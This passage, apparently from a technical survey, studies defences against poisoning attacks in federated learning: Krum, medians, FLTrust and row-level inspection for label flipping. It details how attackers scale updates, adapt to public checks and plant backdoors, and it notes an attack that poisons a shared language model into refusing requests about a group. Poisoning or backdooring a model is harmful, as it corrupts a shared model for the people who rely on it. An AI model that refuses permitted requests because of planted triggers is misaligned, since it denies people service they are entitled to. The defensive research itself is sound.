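The distance between two updates depends on their directions as well as their lengths. Directions are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For two updates of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. Suppose the updates from any two honest hospitals have a cosine of 0.5, and the malicious hospital's update has a cosine of 0.4 with each honest one. With $f = 1$, each score covers 17 neighbours.

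| Update | Squared distance to an honest update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 17.0 |
| Malicious, unscaled | 2 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2 | 20.4 |
| Malicious, scaled by 20 | 400 + 1 − 2 × 20 × 0.4 = 385 | 6,545 |

Krum would avoid the malicious update in both cases, but by a far narrower margin without scaling. Real honest updates vary much more irregularly than in this example, and that variation could easily hide a gap of 3.4.

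The mathematical guarantee behind Krum needs $K > 2f+2$, so twenty hospitals could include up to eight malicious ones. It also needs honest updates to be independent draws from the same distribution, and those draws have to lie close together. If $g$ is their true mean, $d$ the number of parameters and $\sigma^2$ the variance of each parameter, then

$$\eta\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \|g\|, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{2\left(K-f+\frac{f(K-f-2)+f^2(K-f-1)}{K-2f-2}\right)}$$

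For $K = 20$ and $f = 1$, $\eta$ is about 6.5. The guarantee therefore requires the typical distance between an honest update and the mean, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$, to be less than about 15% of the mean's length, which would give any two honest updates a cosine of about 0.98 or more. At a cosine of 0.5, the distance equals the mean's length, so the guarantee does not cover these hospitals.

Using one update per round also wastes the work of the other nineteen hospitals. Multi-Krum therefore averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. Practitioners have long preferred it, but no one had proved it robust until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026). The paper's limits on Multi-Krum's error are never worse than those for Krum and are better in realistic conditions.

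### Median and trimmed mean

The server can treat each parameter separately instead of judging whole updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the twenty hospitals' values for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the remaining $K-2k$.

For example, the nineteen honest hospitals might propose changes from 0.015 to 0.105, in steps of 0.005, to the weight that links an image feature to collapsed lung. The average and median of these changes are both 0.060. The malicious hospital proposes −0.14, which becomes −2.8 after scaling.

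| Rule | Malicious value −0.14 | Malicious value −2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | −0.083 |
| Median | 0.0575 | 0.0575 |
| Trimmed mean, $k=1$ | 0.0575 | 0.0575 |

The attacker can move the median by only half a place in the ranking, however extreme a value it submits. Here that is half of the 0.005 gap between neighbouring honest values. If the honest hospitals' values were ten times as far apart, the same attacker could move the median ten times as far.

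Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They assumed that every client holds $n$ examples drawn at random from the same distribution. If a share $\delta$ of the $K$ clients is malicious, no method can bring the error below about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\delta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors, even when the loss has a single, well-shaped minimum. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and so does the median when clients hold at least about as many examples as there are clients. With twenty hospitals and one attacker, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $1/\sqrt{K}$ is 0.22, so the attacker would add much less error than the ordinary chance differences between the hospitals' samples. This is an encouraging result for federations whose members all see the same mix of patients, but hospitals rarely do.

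### Comparing directions with trusted data

All the rules so far judge clients against one another, so they fail when most clients are malicious. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) gave the server a reference of its own in *FLTrust*. The server collects a small, clean training set and trains on it in every round, as if it were a client, to get its own update $g_0$. It then gives each client a trust score, the cosine similarity to $g_0$ with negative values set to zero, and rescales every update to the length of $g_0$:

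$$T_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, g_0)\big), \qquad G_t = G_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

The rescaling removes any advantage from length, and an update that points away from the server's own has no effect at all.

In tests on six datasets, fewer than 100 trusted examples kept the shared model about as accurate as one trained by plain averaging without an attack. This held even when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious and had adapted their attack to the rule. On handwritten digits, the error rate stayed at 4%. By contrast, an attack designed against Krum raised the error of a Krum-trained model from 10% to 90%.

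The method depends on the trusted data resembling the clients' data, which is harder to ensure for a rare disease. If collapsed lungs make up 1% of X-rays, a random set of 100 trusted images has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of containing none. The server's update then holds almost no information about the category under attack. If that update has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the update from each of the 19 honest hospitals and 0.4 with the malicious one, the attacker's weight in the average falls only from 5% to 0.4/(19 × 0.5 + 0.4) = 4.0%. The attacker gains nothing by scaling up its update, but it keeps most of its ordinary influence.

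### Clusters and histories

Other rules cluster the updates. *FLAME* (2021) uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that links updates to their neighbours and builds a tree of ever larger groups. FLAME considers only groups of at least $K/2+1$ clients, keeps the one with the most even density and rejects every update outside it as noise. With twenty hospitals, the group must have at least eleven members, so FLAME could reject up to nine. The method assumes that honest clients form a single dense majority, which might not be true of a federation of twelve general hospitals and eight children's hospitals.

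DeepSight examines both the parameters and the behavior of the clients' models. According to *Venomancer* (2024), the server feeds random inputs to the models and compares the activations in their output layers. *Venomancer*'s own test of DeepSight used three sets of 20,000 inputs. The idea is that models trained on similar data should respond to random inputs in similar ways, so an honest hospital with unusual data may stand out here too.

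FLDetector follows each client over time. According to *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, it relies on honest updates satisfying certain consistency constraints from round to round that malicious ones violate. Calculus suggests why honest clients are consistent. Their data stay the same, so their gradients $g_i$ change only because the shared model has changed:

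$$g_i^{\,t} \approx g_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(G_t - G_{t-1})$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the client's loss. A client whose updates depart from this pattern is probably not training normally on a fixed dataset. But the formula holds for any fixed dataset, including one with false labels. An employee who relabels the images once, before training begins, leaves the hospital with an unusual but perfectly consistent history.

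### Two checks against a lone attacker

Bhagoji and colleagues defined two checks that a server could run on each update, to see how visible their own attack would be in the experiment with ten clients and the single sandal.

The accuracy check uses labelled validation data. The server adds client $i$'s update alone to the shared model and measures the result's overall accuracy. It does the same with the combined updates of all the other clients, and flags client $i$ if its accuracy is lower by more than a threshold $\gamma$:

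$$A(\text{all others}) - A(G_{t-1}+\Delta_i) \ge \gamma$$

The distance check works without data. For each client, the server records the smallest and largest distance from its update to any other, a range $[R_i^{\min}, R_i^{\max}]$. It compares this range with the smallest distance $L$ and the largest distance $U$ that occur among the remaining clients, and flags client $i$ if

$$\max\big(|R_i^{\max}-L|,\ |R_i^{\min}-U|\big) \ge \kappa$$

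The threshold $\kappa$, like $\gamma$, is the server's choice and can change from round to round.

The plain scaled attack failed both checks. The accuracy of the malicious client's model never came within $\gamma$, set at 10 percentage points, of the shared model's accuracy. The distances between the malicious update and the others also shrank steadily over the rounds, while the honest clients' distances to one another stayed about the same. Both checks are public, however, and Bhagoji and colleagues showed that attackers who know the checks can satisfy them. An adapted version of the attack passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds, and a further version passed both checks in almost every round.

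They then replaced plain averaging with the robust rules. Krum picked the adapted attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the shared model misclassified the sandal while still performing well overall. Krum applies only one update per round, so when it picks the wrong one, a client with a tenth of the votes determines the whole change to the model. With the median, an unscaled malicious update still made the model give the wrong answer in 11 of 14 rounds, with a confidence close to 0.9. The data was evenly spread in both tests, which should have made a malicious update easier to spot.

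The result is consistent with the proofs. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that robust rules are designed to make training converge to a working model, and a targeted attacker wants a working model too. The proofs also assume conditions that neural networks generally don't meet.

In the hospital example, even an unskilled attacker could pass the accuracy check. An update that made the model miss every collapsed lung would lower overall accuracy by only 0.85 points, far below a 10-point threshold. A half-point threshold would catch it but would also flag honest hospitals, whose locally trained models vary by at least that much.

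### When the unusual client is honest

In the twenty-hospital example, the malicious update had a cosine of 0.4 with the others. An honest update from a specialist centre could have the same cosine. Krum would then give both hospitals a score of 20.4, and FLTrust would give both the same reduced weight. A server that rejected both would lose the best source of data on rare diseases.

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) studies federations without a server, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. A client whose data come mostly from one category naturally sends updates that push the model towards that category, and its neighbours may mistake this for a planted backdoor. When each client decided alone which updates were suspicious and rejected those, attack success was low, but accuracy fell sharply as the data became more uneven. The proposed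 defence has neighbours reconstruct the suspected trigger separately and compare results, since the reconstructions are similar only when the trigger is real. It doesn't help against label flipping, which has no trigger to reconstruct.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that no rule can entirely remove the ambiguity between an honest outlier and an attacker. The core of the argument can be shown with a single parameter that nineteen hospitals want to leave unchanged and a twentieth wants to raise by $L$. If the twentieth hospital is an honest specialist, the right answer is the average over all twenty, $L/20$. If it is an attacker, the right answer is the average over the other nineteen, which is zero. The server receives the same twenty numbers in both cases and must return the same answer, so in one of them it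 is wrong by at least $L/40$.

More generally, let the unusual clients make up a share $\delta$. The server's error is then at least $\delta L/2$. The spread among honest clients, $\zeta^2$, is their average squared distance from their own mean, and in the specialist case it equals $\delta(1-\delta)L^2$. Putting the two together gives

$$\text{error}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\delta^2L^2}{4} \;=\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)}$$

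Their theorem extends this to whole models and to any training method. Let $f$ be the average loss of the honest clients and $\hat{x}$ the model that training produces. In the worst case,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|^2 \;\ge\; \Omega(\delta\,\zeta^2)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". A fully trained model would have a gradient of zero, because the honest clients together would have no reason to change it further. This one keeps a gradient that grows with the malicious share and with the spread. More rounds of training don't reduce it, and neither does more computing power. In the one-parameter example, the error is at least 0.11 times $\zeta$ with one suspect in twenty, and 0.21 times $\zeta$ with three. If all hospitals had identical data, $\zeta$ would be zero and the bound would vanish.

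The bound also doesn't determine where in the model the error ends up, so an error that is small overall could fall entirely on one rare disease. Karimireddy and colleagues study overall accuracy, not accuracy on any part of the task, and they describe targeted attacks on uneven data as an open problem.

Robust rules can cause that failure even without an attacker. Suppose that three of the twenty hospitals treat a rare tumour and each sends an update that raises a weight by 0.40, while the other seventeen, which have no such images, each lower it by 0.01. The mean rises by 0.05, but the median falls by 0.01 in every round, so the model gradually loses its ability to recognise the tumour. The defence then has much the same effect as the network attacker who blocked updates from the clients that held a category. The trimmed mean with $k = 1$ is less harmful and raises the weight by 0.036.

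Karimireddy and colleagues observed this in an experiment with no attacker. Twenty clients trained a model to read handwritten digits. Each digit was rarer than the one before, and the digits were spread unevenly among the clients. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 89.9% and the median 80.4%, because their models learned only the two or three most common digits. When the same rare and common digits were spread evenly, both rules reached about 98%. In a second experiment, 5 of 25 clients were malicious but sent only updates that an honest client could have sent. Plain averaging reached 92.7%, the median 64.3% and Krum 37.3%.

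One rule held up in both experiments. Centred clipping starts from a guess $v$ of the average update, and limits how far each client can pull the result away from it:

$$v + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i (\Delta_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_i - v\|}\right)$$

Clipping reached 98.8% without attackers and 91.5% with them, because it shortens unusual updates without discarding them. However, an attacker who doesn't scale up their update keeps nearly full influence, and the right value of $\tau$ depends on how much the honest clients differ, which the server doesn't know.

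For the other rules, Karimireddy and colleagues suggest bucketing. The server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the group averages, which resemble one another more than single updates do. With groups of two, accuracy in the experiment without attackers rose from 89.9% to 93.3% for Krum and from 80.4% to 95.6% for the median. However, one attacker contaminates the average of its whole group. If twenty hospitals are paired, one attacker corrupts one of the ten averages, so the malicious share doubles from 5% to 10%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that shuffling can't guarantee more similar groups in every round, and that rounds with a bad shuffle give the attacker the best opportunity.

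A model flexible enough to fit every client's data at once offers one way around the theorem, because honest updates become more alike as training goes on and $\zeta$ shrinks. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the true optimum if the share of malicious clients is small enough. They believe that a model can fit every client's data in most realistic settings, but this is less certain in medicine, where two hospitals may label the same kind of image differently and no model can agree with both.

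### Measurements from 2026

Recent tests consistently show that unevenness weakens most defences, but they also show large differences between the rules. *BackDFL*, a benchmark that Bouchiha, Blanc and Han published in August 2026, tests 13 defences against the same attacks. Its standard setting resembles a hospital federation in having twenty clients that all take part in every round. Three of the twenty (15%) are malicious, and each plants a trigger in a quarter of its training data. Most of the experiments have no server, however, so each client exchanges models with ten neighbours and screens only what it receives from them.

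The table averages their results over three attacks, for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and for GTSRB (traffic signs). Each result is the attack success rate in the worst-affected honest client.

| Defence | Photographs, even data | Photographs, uneven data | Traffic signs, even data | Traffic signs, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | 42% | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| Multi-Krum | 42% | 59% | 5% | 82% |
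| Trimmed mean | 40% | 52% | 40% | 39% |
| FLAME | 47% | 52% | 8% | 37% |
| DeepSight | 35% | 46% | 45% | 54% |

On traffic signs, Multi-Krum went from the best of the five defences to the worst when the data became uneven. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on similarity between clients. The results for the length limit and the trimmed mean hardly changed, but neither had been very effective on even data. The attack matters as much as the data. The strongest of the three attacks succeeded at least 67% of the time on the photographs against every defence, whether the data was even or uneven.

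A central server helps considerably. In a comparison that used one, with smartphone motion data and one of the weaker attacks, Multi-Krum and FLAME held the attack's success rate to about 16% to 21%. The length limit and DeepSight did not contain the attack, and the highest success rate among the weaker defences was 84%. Accuracy on ordinary data was at least 94% under every method, so it did not show which defences had failed.

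*When Does Trust Help?* (Tusar and Sazid, October 2026) tests FLTrust while avoiding several flaws common in earlier evaluations. Tusar and Sazid trained network intrusion detectors with ten clients, two of them malicious, and ran each configuration with six random seeds. They kept the server's trusted data, at least 1,024 records, separate from the clients' data, and kept information from the test data out of training. Some earlier studies had done neither, which can make a defence look better than it is.

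With a strong trigger, FLTrust hardly reduced the attack's success rate on two of the three datasets. The rate was 93% on the first, against 95% for plain averaging, and close to 100% on the second. On the third, FLTrust lowered it from 99.9% to 58.6%. On the first dataset, FLTrust still raised the macro-F1 score (a measure of precision and recall, averaged equally over the categories) from 0.30 to 0.63. The malicious clients were also sending updates that damaged the whole model, and FLTrust countered those well. With the weakest trigger, FLTrust cut the success rate from 40% to 23%, but at four times that strength every defence failed.

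It is unclear how much of the older evidence would hold up under such care. With three seeds, Tusar and Sazid's own defence had a large advantage over FLTrust on one dataset, but the advantage disappeared with six. When they let their defence test for the attacker's exact trigger, which a real server wouldn't know, the attack's success rate dropped from 49% to 12%. They suspect that this kind of hidden knowledge explains much of the success that earlier studies reported for defences.

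Recent evidence also supports the other term in the bound, the malicious share. In *SoK* (November 2026), Lian, Zeng and Wang ran 875 federated training runs and compared attacks by one malicious client with attacks by several. Adding malicious clients raised the success rate with every random seed in all 30 configurations, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. In one setting with scaled updates, a single attacker that injected its update four times came within 6.1 points of the success rate of four attackers. Attack success may therefore depend on the total amount of poisoned training rather than the number of attackers, which would be a concern for a federation in which one malicious hospital takes part in every round.

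All three studies measure trigger backdoors rather than loss of recall in one category. A defence might detect flipped labels but miss triggers, or the reverse, so the studies' percentages don't apply to the collapsed-lung case.

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) measured what that case requires in *GShield*. Their fifty simulated clients held uneven data, half of them took part in each round, and the malicious ones relabelled one category as another after five rounds of honest training. The table shows recall for the attacked category on a set of network traffic records. (The paper's tables and text disagree about which of its two traffic datasets these results belong to.)

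| Malicious clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 15% | 35% | 36% |
| 10% | 60% | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| 15% | 30% | 27% | 53% | 45% |
| 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a quarter of the clients malicious, recall for the targeted category fell to zero under all four rules, yet the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall over the whole test, were between 0.70 and 0.72. On the other traffic dataset, recall fell to between 53% and 60% while F1 stayed above 0.95. Clothing images were much less vulnerable, with recall above 80% under every rule.

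In these results, recall was lower with 5% malicious clients than with 10%. No rule should do better against more attackers, so the difference may reflect which clients happened to be selected in the last rounds, as in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments. The comparison also includes neither plain averaging nor a federation without attackers, so it doesn't show how much loss the rules prevented, or how much they caused by discarding honest clients with unusual data. GShield kept recall between 77% and 89% on the same traffic records. It assumes that the first rounds are free of attackers, and it compares only the output layer's part of each update, which leaves out most of the update.

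## Inspecting the parameters tied to each category

GShield kept more recall than the whole-update rules while using only the output layer. This can work because relabelling collapsed lungs as normal mainly changes the output-layer weights for those two findings, as the gradient calculation shows. The weights for one category are called a row because the output layer is a table with one row per category.

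### A deviation measured in two ways

Suppose the twenty hospitals train a network with ten million parameters and 512 output weights per finding. The row for collapsed lung then makes up 0.005% of the parameters. As before, every update has length 1, and any two honest updates have a cosine of 0.5. Within each update, the collapsed-lung row has length 0.01, and honest rows also have a cosine of 0.5 with one another. The malicious hospital sends the update it would have sent honestly, except that this row points the opposite way. (A real label flip also changes the row for normal and, slightly, the earlier layers.)

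The squared distance between two vectors of length $\ell$ with cosine $c$ between them is $2\ell^2(1-c)$. For the row, this gives 2 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.0001 between two honest hospitals and 2 × 0.0001 × 1.5 = 0.0003 between the malicious hospital and an honest one. The remaining parameters add 0.9999 to the squared distance in both cases.

| Squared distance measured on | Honest to honest | Malicious to honest |
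|---|---|---|
| All 10,000,000 parameters | 1.0000 | 1.0002 |
| The 512 weights for collapsed lung | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |

In the row, the squared distance between the malicious hospital and an honest one is three times the squared distance between two honest hospitals, so the malicious hospital is about 1.7 times as far away. Across the whole update, its squared distance is only 0.02% larger. Krum would score the malicious update 17.0034 and an honest one 17, and the ordinary variation between hospitals would hide that difference.

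Jebreel and colleagues measured the effect in ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters. One of 20 clients trained on its share of CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, then repeated the training after relabelling its cat images as dogs. The researchers compared the gradients from the two runs.

| Part of the update | Length, honest | Length, false labels | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
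| Whole update | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.41° |
| Output layer | 72.94 | 100.23 | 69° |
| Rows for cat and dog | 23.38 | 64.43 | 115° |
| Other eight rows | 55.30 | 65.95 | 18° |

The first line probably overstates the dilution. At the step size they used, a length of 351,123 would mean the average parameter moved by about 1, a hundred times as far as in the output layer. That is implausible for ordinary weights, so the figure may include running counters that the network stores alongside its weights. This doesn't affect the other lines.

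Dilution matters less in small models. In a digit recogniser with about 22,000 parameters and evenly spread data, honest and false updates separated clearly whichever part the researchers plotted. With ResNet18, the two separated only in the output layer, and when the data were also uneven, only the two affected rows separated them clearly.

### Plotting one suspected category

Tolpegin and colleagues proposed an early method of this kind. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most and describes each point by its position along them. The server proceeds as follows:

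1. It chooses a category that it suspects is under attack.
2. For every client in every round of a chosen period, it subtracts the shared model from the client's model and keeps only that category's row.
3. It rescales the collected rows so that each weight has a mean of zero and a variance of one.
4. It reduces each row to two numbers by principal component analysis and plots them as a point.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with data spread evenly across 50 clients, 2% to 20% of them malicious. In every plot, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even when only one client was malicious. Pooling the rounds helps because, with five clients per round from round 10 to round 200, the plot contains about 950 points, and a single client contributes about 19 of them.

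The procedure ends with a plot, and someone still has to decide which points to reject. Tolpegin and colleagues don't report recall after removing the suspects or compare the method with Krum or the median. The closest evidence that removal would help is their finding that recall recovered after the attackers left in round 75.

If the server doesn't know which category to inspect, it can repeat the analysis for each one. This takes little computing but raises the risk of a false alarm. If 5% of plots showed a suspicious cluster when there was no attack, and the plots were independent, checking ten categories would give a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The server doesn't need to guess the replacement label, because relabelling lowers the attacked category's row whatever the new label is.

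### Finding the two affected categories

Jebreel and colleagues removed the need to guess. Late in training, only the rows of the two categories involved in a label flip keep large gradients. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It measures the length of each client's gradient in each row and adds up the lengths over all clients. The two categories with the largest totals are the suspects.
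2. It splits the clients into two clusters by their gradients in those two rows, using k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the assignment stops changing.
3. It gives each cluster a score and removes the cluster with the lower one.
4. It averages the remaining updates as usual.

For a cluster $C$ among $K$ clients, with $\theta_{ij}$ the angle between the gradients of clients $i$ and $j$, the score is

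$$s(C) = \frac{|C|}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\max_{j\in C}\theta_{ij}$$

A cluster's score is its share of the clients multiplied by the average angle between each member's gradient and the most distant other gradient in the cluster. Small, tightly packed clusters get low scores, and attackers who make the same false claim tend to form tight clusters because their gradients are similar. If six of twenty hospitals were malicious, with an average largest angle of 40° against 90° for the honest ones, the malicious cluster would score 0.3 × 40 = 12 and the honest cluster 0.7 × 90 = 63, so the server would remove the six malicious hospitals.

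The tests covered handwritten digits with 100 clients, and CIFAR-10 and film reviews with 20 clients each. Between 10% and 50% of the clients relabelled one category. When the digits were spread evenly across clients, nearly every rule, including the median and Multi-Krum, kept its recall with up to 40% attackers. On CIFAR-10, the rules that use whole updates got worse as attackers increased, while the new method excluded every attacker even when half of the clients were attackers.

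Most of the recall results appear only as curves, but the paper gives figures for how much recall fluctuated during training (its standard deviation divided by its mean). With 40% attackers and evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, this was 0.14 for the new method, 0.26 for plain averaging, 0.31 for the median and 1.25 for Multi-Krum. Plain averaging without an attack gave 0.13. With uneven data, it was 0.15 for the new method and 0.28 for both averaging and the median. *LFighter* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2024) gave the method its current name.

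### Weighting clients by their history

*FL-Defender* (Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, 2022) uses the whole output layer and reduces the weight of suspicious clients instead of removing a cluster. The server computes the cosine similarity between every pair of output-layer gradients, so each of twenty clients gets a list of twenty similarities. Principal component analysis compresses each list to two numbers, and the median of these pairs is the centre. The server then measures each client's cosine similarity to the centre and adds it to a running total from earlier rounds.

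The server turns the totals into weights by subtracting the first quartile (the value below which a quarter of the totals lie), setting negative results to zero and dividing the rest by the largest. A client that repeatedly departs from the centre therefore loses all its influence, while a client that does so once loses little.

The table shows recall for dogs on CIFAR-10 when 4 of 20 clients relabelled their dog images as cats. FoolsGold, from the 2018 paper on fake clients, also examines the output layer and lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar to one another.

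| Rule | Part of the update compared | Recall, even data | Recall, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | None | 44.0% | 44.2% |
| Median | Whole | 54.2% | 48.8% |
| Trimmed mean | Whole | 47.7% | 42.6% |
| Multi-Krum | Whole | 38.9% | 21.5% |
| FoolsGold | Output layer | 63.0% | 51.1% |
| FL-Defender | Output layer | 65.1% | 58.1% |

Without attackers, FL-Defender's recall was 67.6% on even data and 66.2% on uneven data, so the attack still lowered it by 2.5 and 8.1 points. Multi-Krum did worse than no defence, which suggests that it often rejected honest updates and kept false ones. On even data, overall accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% under all six rules, so it did not reflect these differences. On uneven data without attackers, FoolsGold lowered recall for dogs to 52.9%, from 66.7% under plain averaging.

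These results support inspecting the output layer, but the defence's own designers produced them, and the two best rules also use each client's history, which the other rules do not. FL-Defender was much less successful against trigger backdoors on uneven CIFAR-10 data, where every rule performed poorly.

### Hospitals with few or no cases

A hospital that relabels all its images of collapsed lungs resembles one that never had any, because neither has an image with that label. The server's ability to tell them apart depends on how well the shared model already recognises the disease.

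Suppose each hospital has 5,000 X-rays, and the model gives collapsed lung an average probability of 0.005 on images that don't show one. The gradient for the category's constant $b_i$ is the sum of $p_i - y_i$ over the images. The table compares three hospitals at two stages of training.

| Hospital | Model 90% sure of a typical case | Model 20% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 50 cases | +20 | −15 |
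| Honest, no cases | +25 | +25 |
| Malicious, 50 cases relabelled | +70 | +35 |

The malicious hospital stands out when the model recognises the disease well. When recognition is poor, the malicious hospital resembles those without cases, and the honest hospital with 50 cases is the outlier. If seventeen of twenty hospitals never see a rare tumour, a clustering rule could therefore remove the honest specialists. This is most likely early in training and for difficult diseases, which most need the specialists' data.

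Both later methods make this worse because they always exclude some clients. As published, LFighter's two-cluster version removes one cluster in every round, even if no client is malicious. FL-Defender sets the weights of about a quarter of the clients to zero, which is five hospitals out of twenty. This does little harm when data is spread evenly, because the hospitals are interchangeable, but with uneven data the same specialist centre could be excluded round after round.

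In GShield, by Sameera K. M. and colleagues, the server clusters the gradients in the first rounds and records the mean and variance of the similarity scores in the main cluster. It later rejects only updates outside the range these set, so it has no fixed quota and can accept every client. But if an employee relabelled the images before training began, the false updates could become part of the reference.

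Jebreel and colleagues also tested the extreme case in which each of 100 clients held only one digit. Ten clients held sevens, and four of those relabelled them as ones. Their updates landed close to those of the ten honest clients holding ones, so splitting the clients into two groups no longer made sense. The method here uses HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLAME, to form one cluster per digit. When two clusters push the same category most strongly, the server removes the smaller one. In the experiment, this excluded no honest clients, not even those holding sevens.

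However, the server must decide which version of the method fits its federation, either from a plot, from the signs of the constants' gradients, or by asking the clients what data they hold. The one-category version rejects every client that belongs to no cluster, and a cluster needs at least two members, so it would probably exclude a centre that is the only one to treat a disease.

### Several attackers acting together

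A coalition is harder to detect if it forms the majority, but the outcome in LFighter doesn't depend on size alone. With the angles from the earlier example, twelve malicious hospitals out of twenty would score 0.6 × 40 = 24 and the eight honest ones 0.4 × 90 = 36, so the server would still remove the malicious cluster. The attackers would have to make up more than 69% of the clients to get the higher score, or more than 50% if both clusters were equally tight.

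Jebreel and colleagues make a stricter assumption that fits rare diseases better. Except in the one-category case, they assume that at most half of the clients that hold the attacked category are malicious. If three hospitals in a federation of twenty treat a tumour, two malicious ones break this assumption, although they are only 10% of the federation. FL-Defender assumes that at most 20% of all clients are malicious. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer justify that limit by the difficulty of compromising many devices among millions, which doesn't apply to the three hospitals.

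### Changes outside the output layer

The argument for inspecting rows assumes that a malicious client changes only its labels and then trains normally. A client that tampers with its update directly may leave no clear trace in the rows, because it can change the earlier layers, which determine the activations that every row receives. A server that inspects only the output layer would miss such changes.

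Some recent defences look beyond the parameters tied to each category but do not compare each update as a single whole. *FedSurrogate* (2026) first identifies the few layers that carry most of a backdoor's signal, then clusters and compares clients on those layers alone. In its tests on small-image datasets, three competing defences often detected fewer than 35% of the malicious clients. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) compares each layer of a client's model with the same layer of the shared model and clusters the results, which keeps large layers from masking small ones. Comparing whole layers is coarser than inspecting each category's parameters, because one category's row is only a tenth of a ten-category output layer.

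### Retests and pretrained models

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods, all on CIFAR-10 with 8 of 20 clients malicious. The table shows overall accuracy averaged over all 100 rounds.

| Rule | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Median | 63.9% | 60.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 32.9% | 44.1% |
| FLAME | 67.3% | 37.8% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues' method | 70.3% | 53.6% |
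| LFighter | 70.0% | 64.6% |

On even data, the two methods that inspect rows did best in this comparison. On uneven data, Tolpegin and colleagues' method did worse than the median, while LFighter still did better than the median. The attackers swapped the labels of all ten categories in pairs, but LFighter searched for only two affected categories. The experiment is therefore a good test of robustness to uneven data but a poor test of how well the methods handle narrow attacks.

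The networks in these label-flipping tests have at most about 12 million parameters, and the two defences by Jebreel and his co-authors were tested on networks trained on small images or film reviews. Many current systems start from a pretrained model instead. The gradient formula $p_i - y_i$ holds for classifiers of any size trained with softmax and cross-entropy. Starting from an accurate model should even sharpen the contrast, as late training does. These studies provide no direct evidence for large models that are fully retrained.

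When clients retrain only the output layer, dilution nearly disappears. In the sketch-recognition experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, each client sent 12,810 of the model's 970,762 parameters. One category's row made up 10% of that update, compared with 0.13% of the full model, so a whole-update rule could work well. The server ran FLTrust with 1,000 trusted images, 100 per category. Three of the ten clients were malicious and held 64% of the circles. The model misclassified 12.6% of circles as donuts under plain averaging and 0.8% under FLTrust.

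FLTrust did not exclude any clients. Honest clients had an average trust score of 0.41 and malicious ones 0.23, which lowered the malicious clients' combined weight from 34% to 19%. This was probably enough to prevent the flip, which only works when most of the pooled circles carry the false label. Both the lower weight and FLTrust's scaling of all updates to equal length reduced the attackers' influence on that pool. This result comes from one run of 50 rounds, and FLTrust gave no protection when all ten clients were malicious.

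### Models without a row for each category

A risk model may have only one output, such as a patient's probability of a stroke within ten years. A logistic regression with 30 predictors has 31 parameters, so there is no dilution and nothing to extract. But it is hard to tell an attack from a real difference between patients. Suppose the model expects 50 strokes among a hospital's 1,000 patients and the records show 30. The gradient for the constant is +20 whether someone deleted 20 strokes from the records or the patients were healthier than the predictors suggest.

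Inspecting output rows is harder in language models because each row corresponds to a word or word fragment, and a harmful behaviour uses the same words as a harmless one. Clients often don't send the output layer anyway. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), federated training of language models to follow instructions mostly uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the server receives only these matrices. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that honest and malicious clients' LoRA updates have distinguishable properties and uses those properties to reduce the weight of malicious clients, but it again compares whole updates.

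Narrow harm is possible in such models too. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients trained a shared language model to refuse requests concerning a chosen group, such as lawyers or gamers. When 10% of clients were malicious and corrupted only their data, the model refused 58.75% of such requests. No single row of the output layer corresponds to lawyers, so a server would have to find this failure by testing the model's answers.

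## Testing the combined model category by category

The server combines the round's updates into a candidate model. Before the federation adopts it, someone runs it on labelled cases and counts the errors in each category. If the model has stopped recognising collapsed lungs, the count will show this, whether the cause is a flipped label, a tampered early layer, a blocked client or an honest mistake. The test works on any model because it needs only labelled cases. It doesn't need individual updates, so it also works under secure aggregation.

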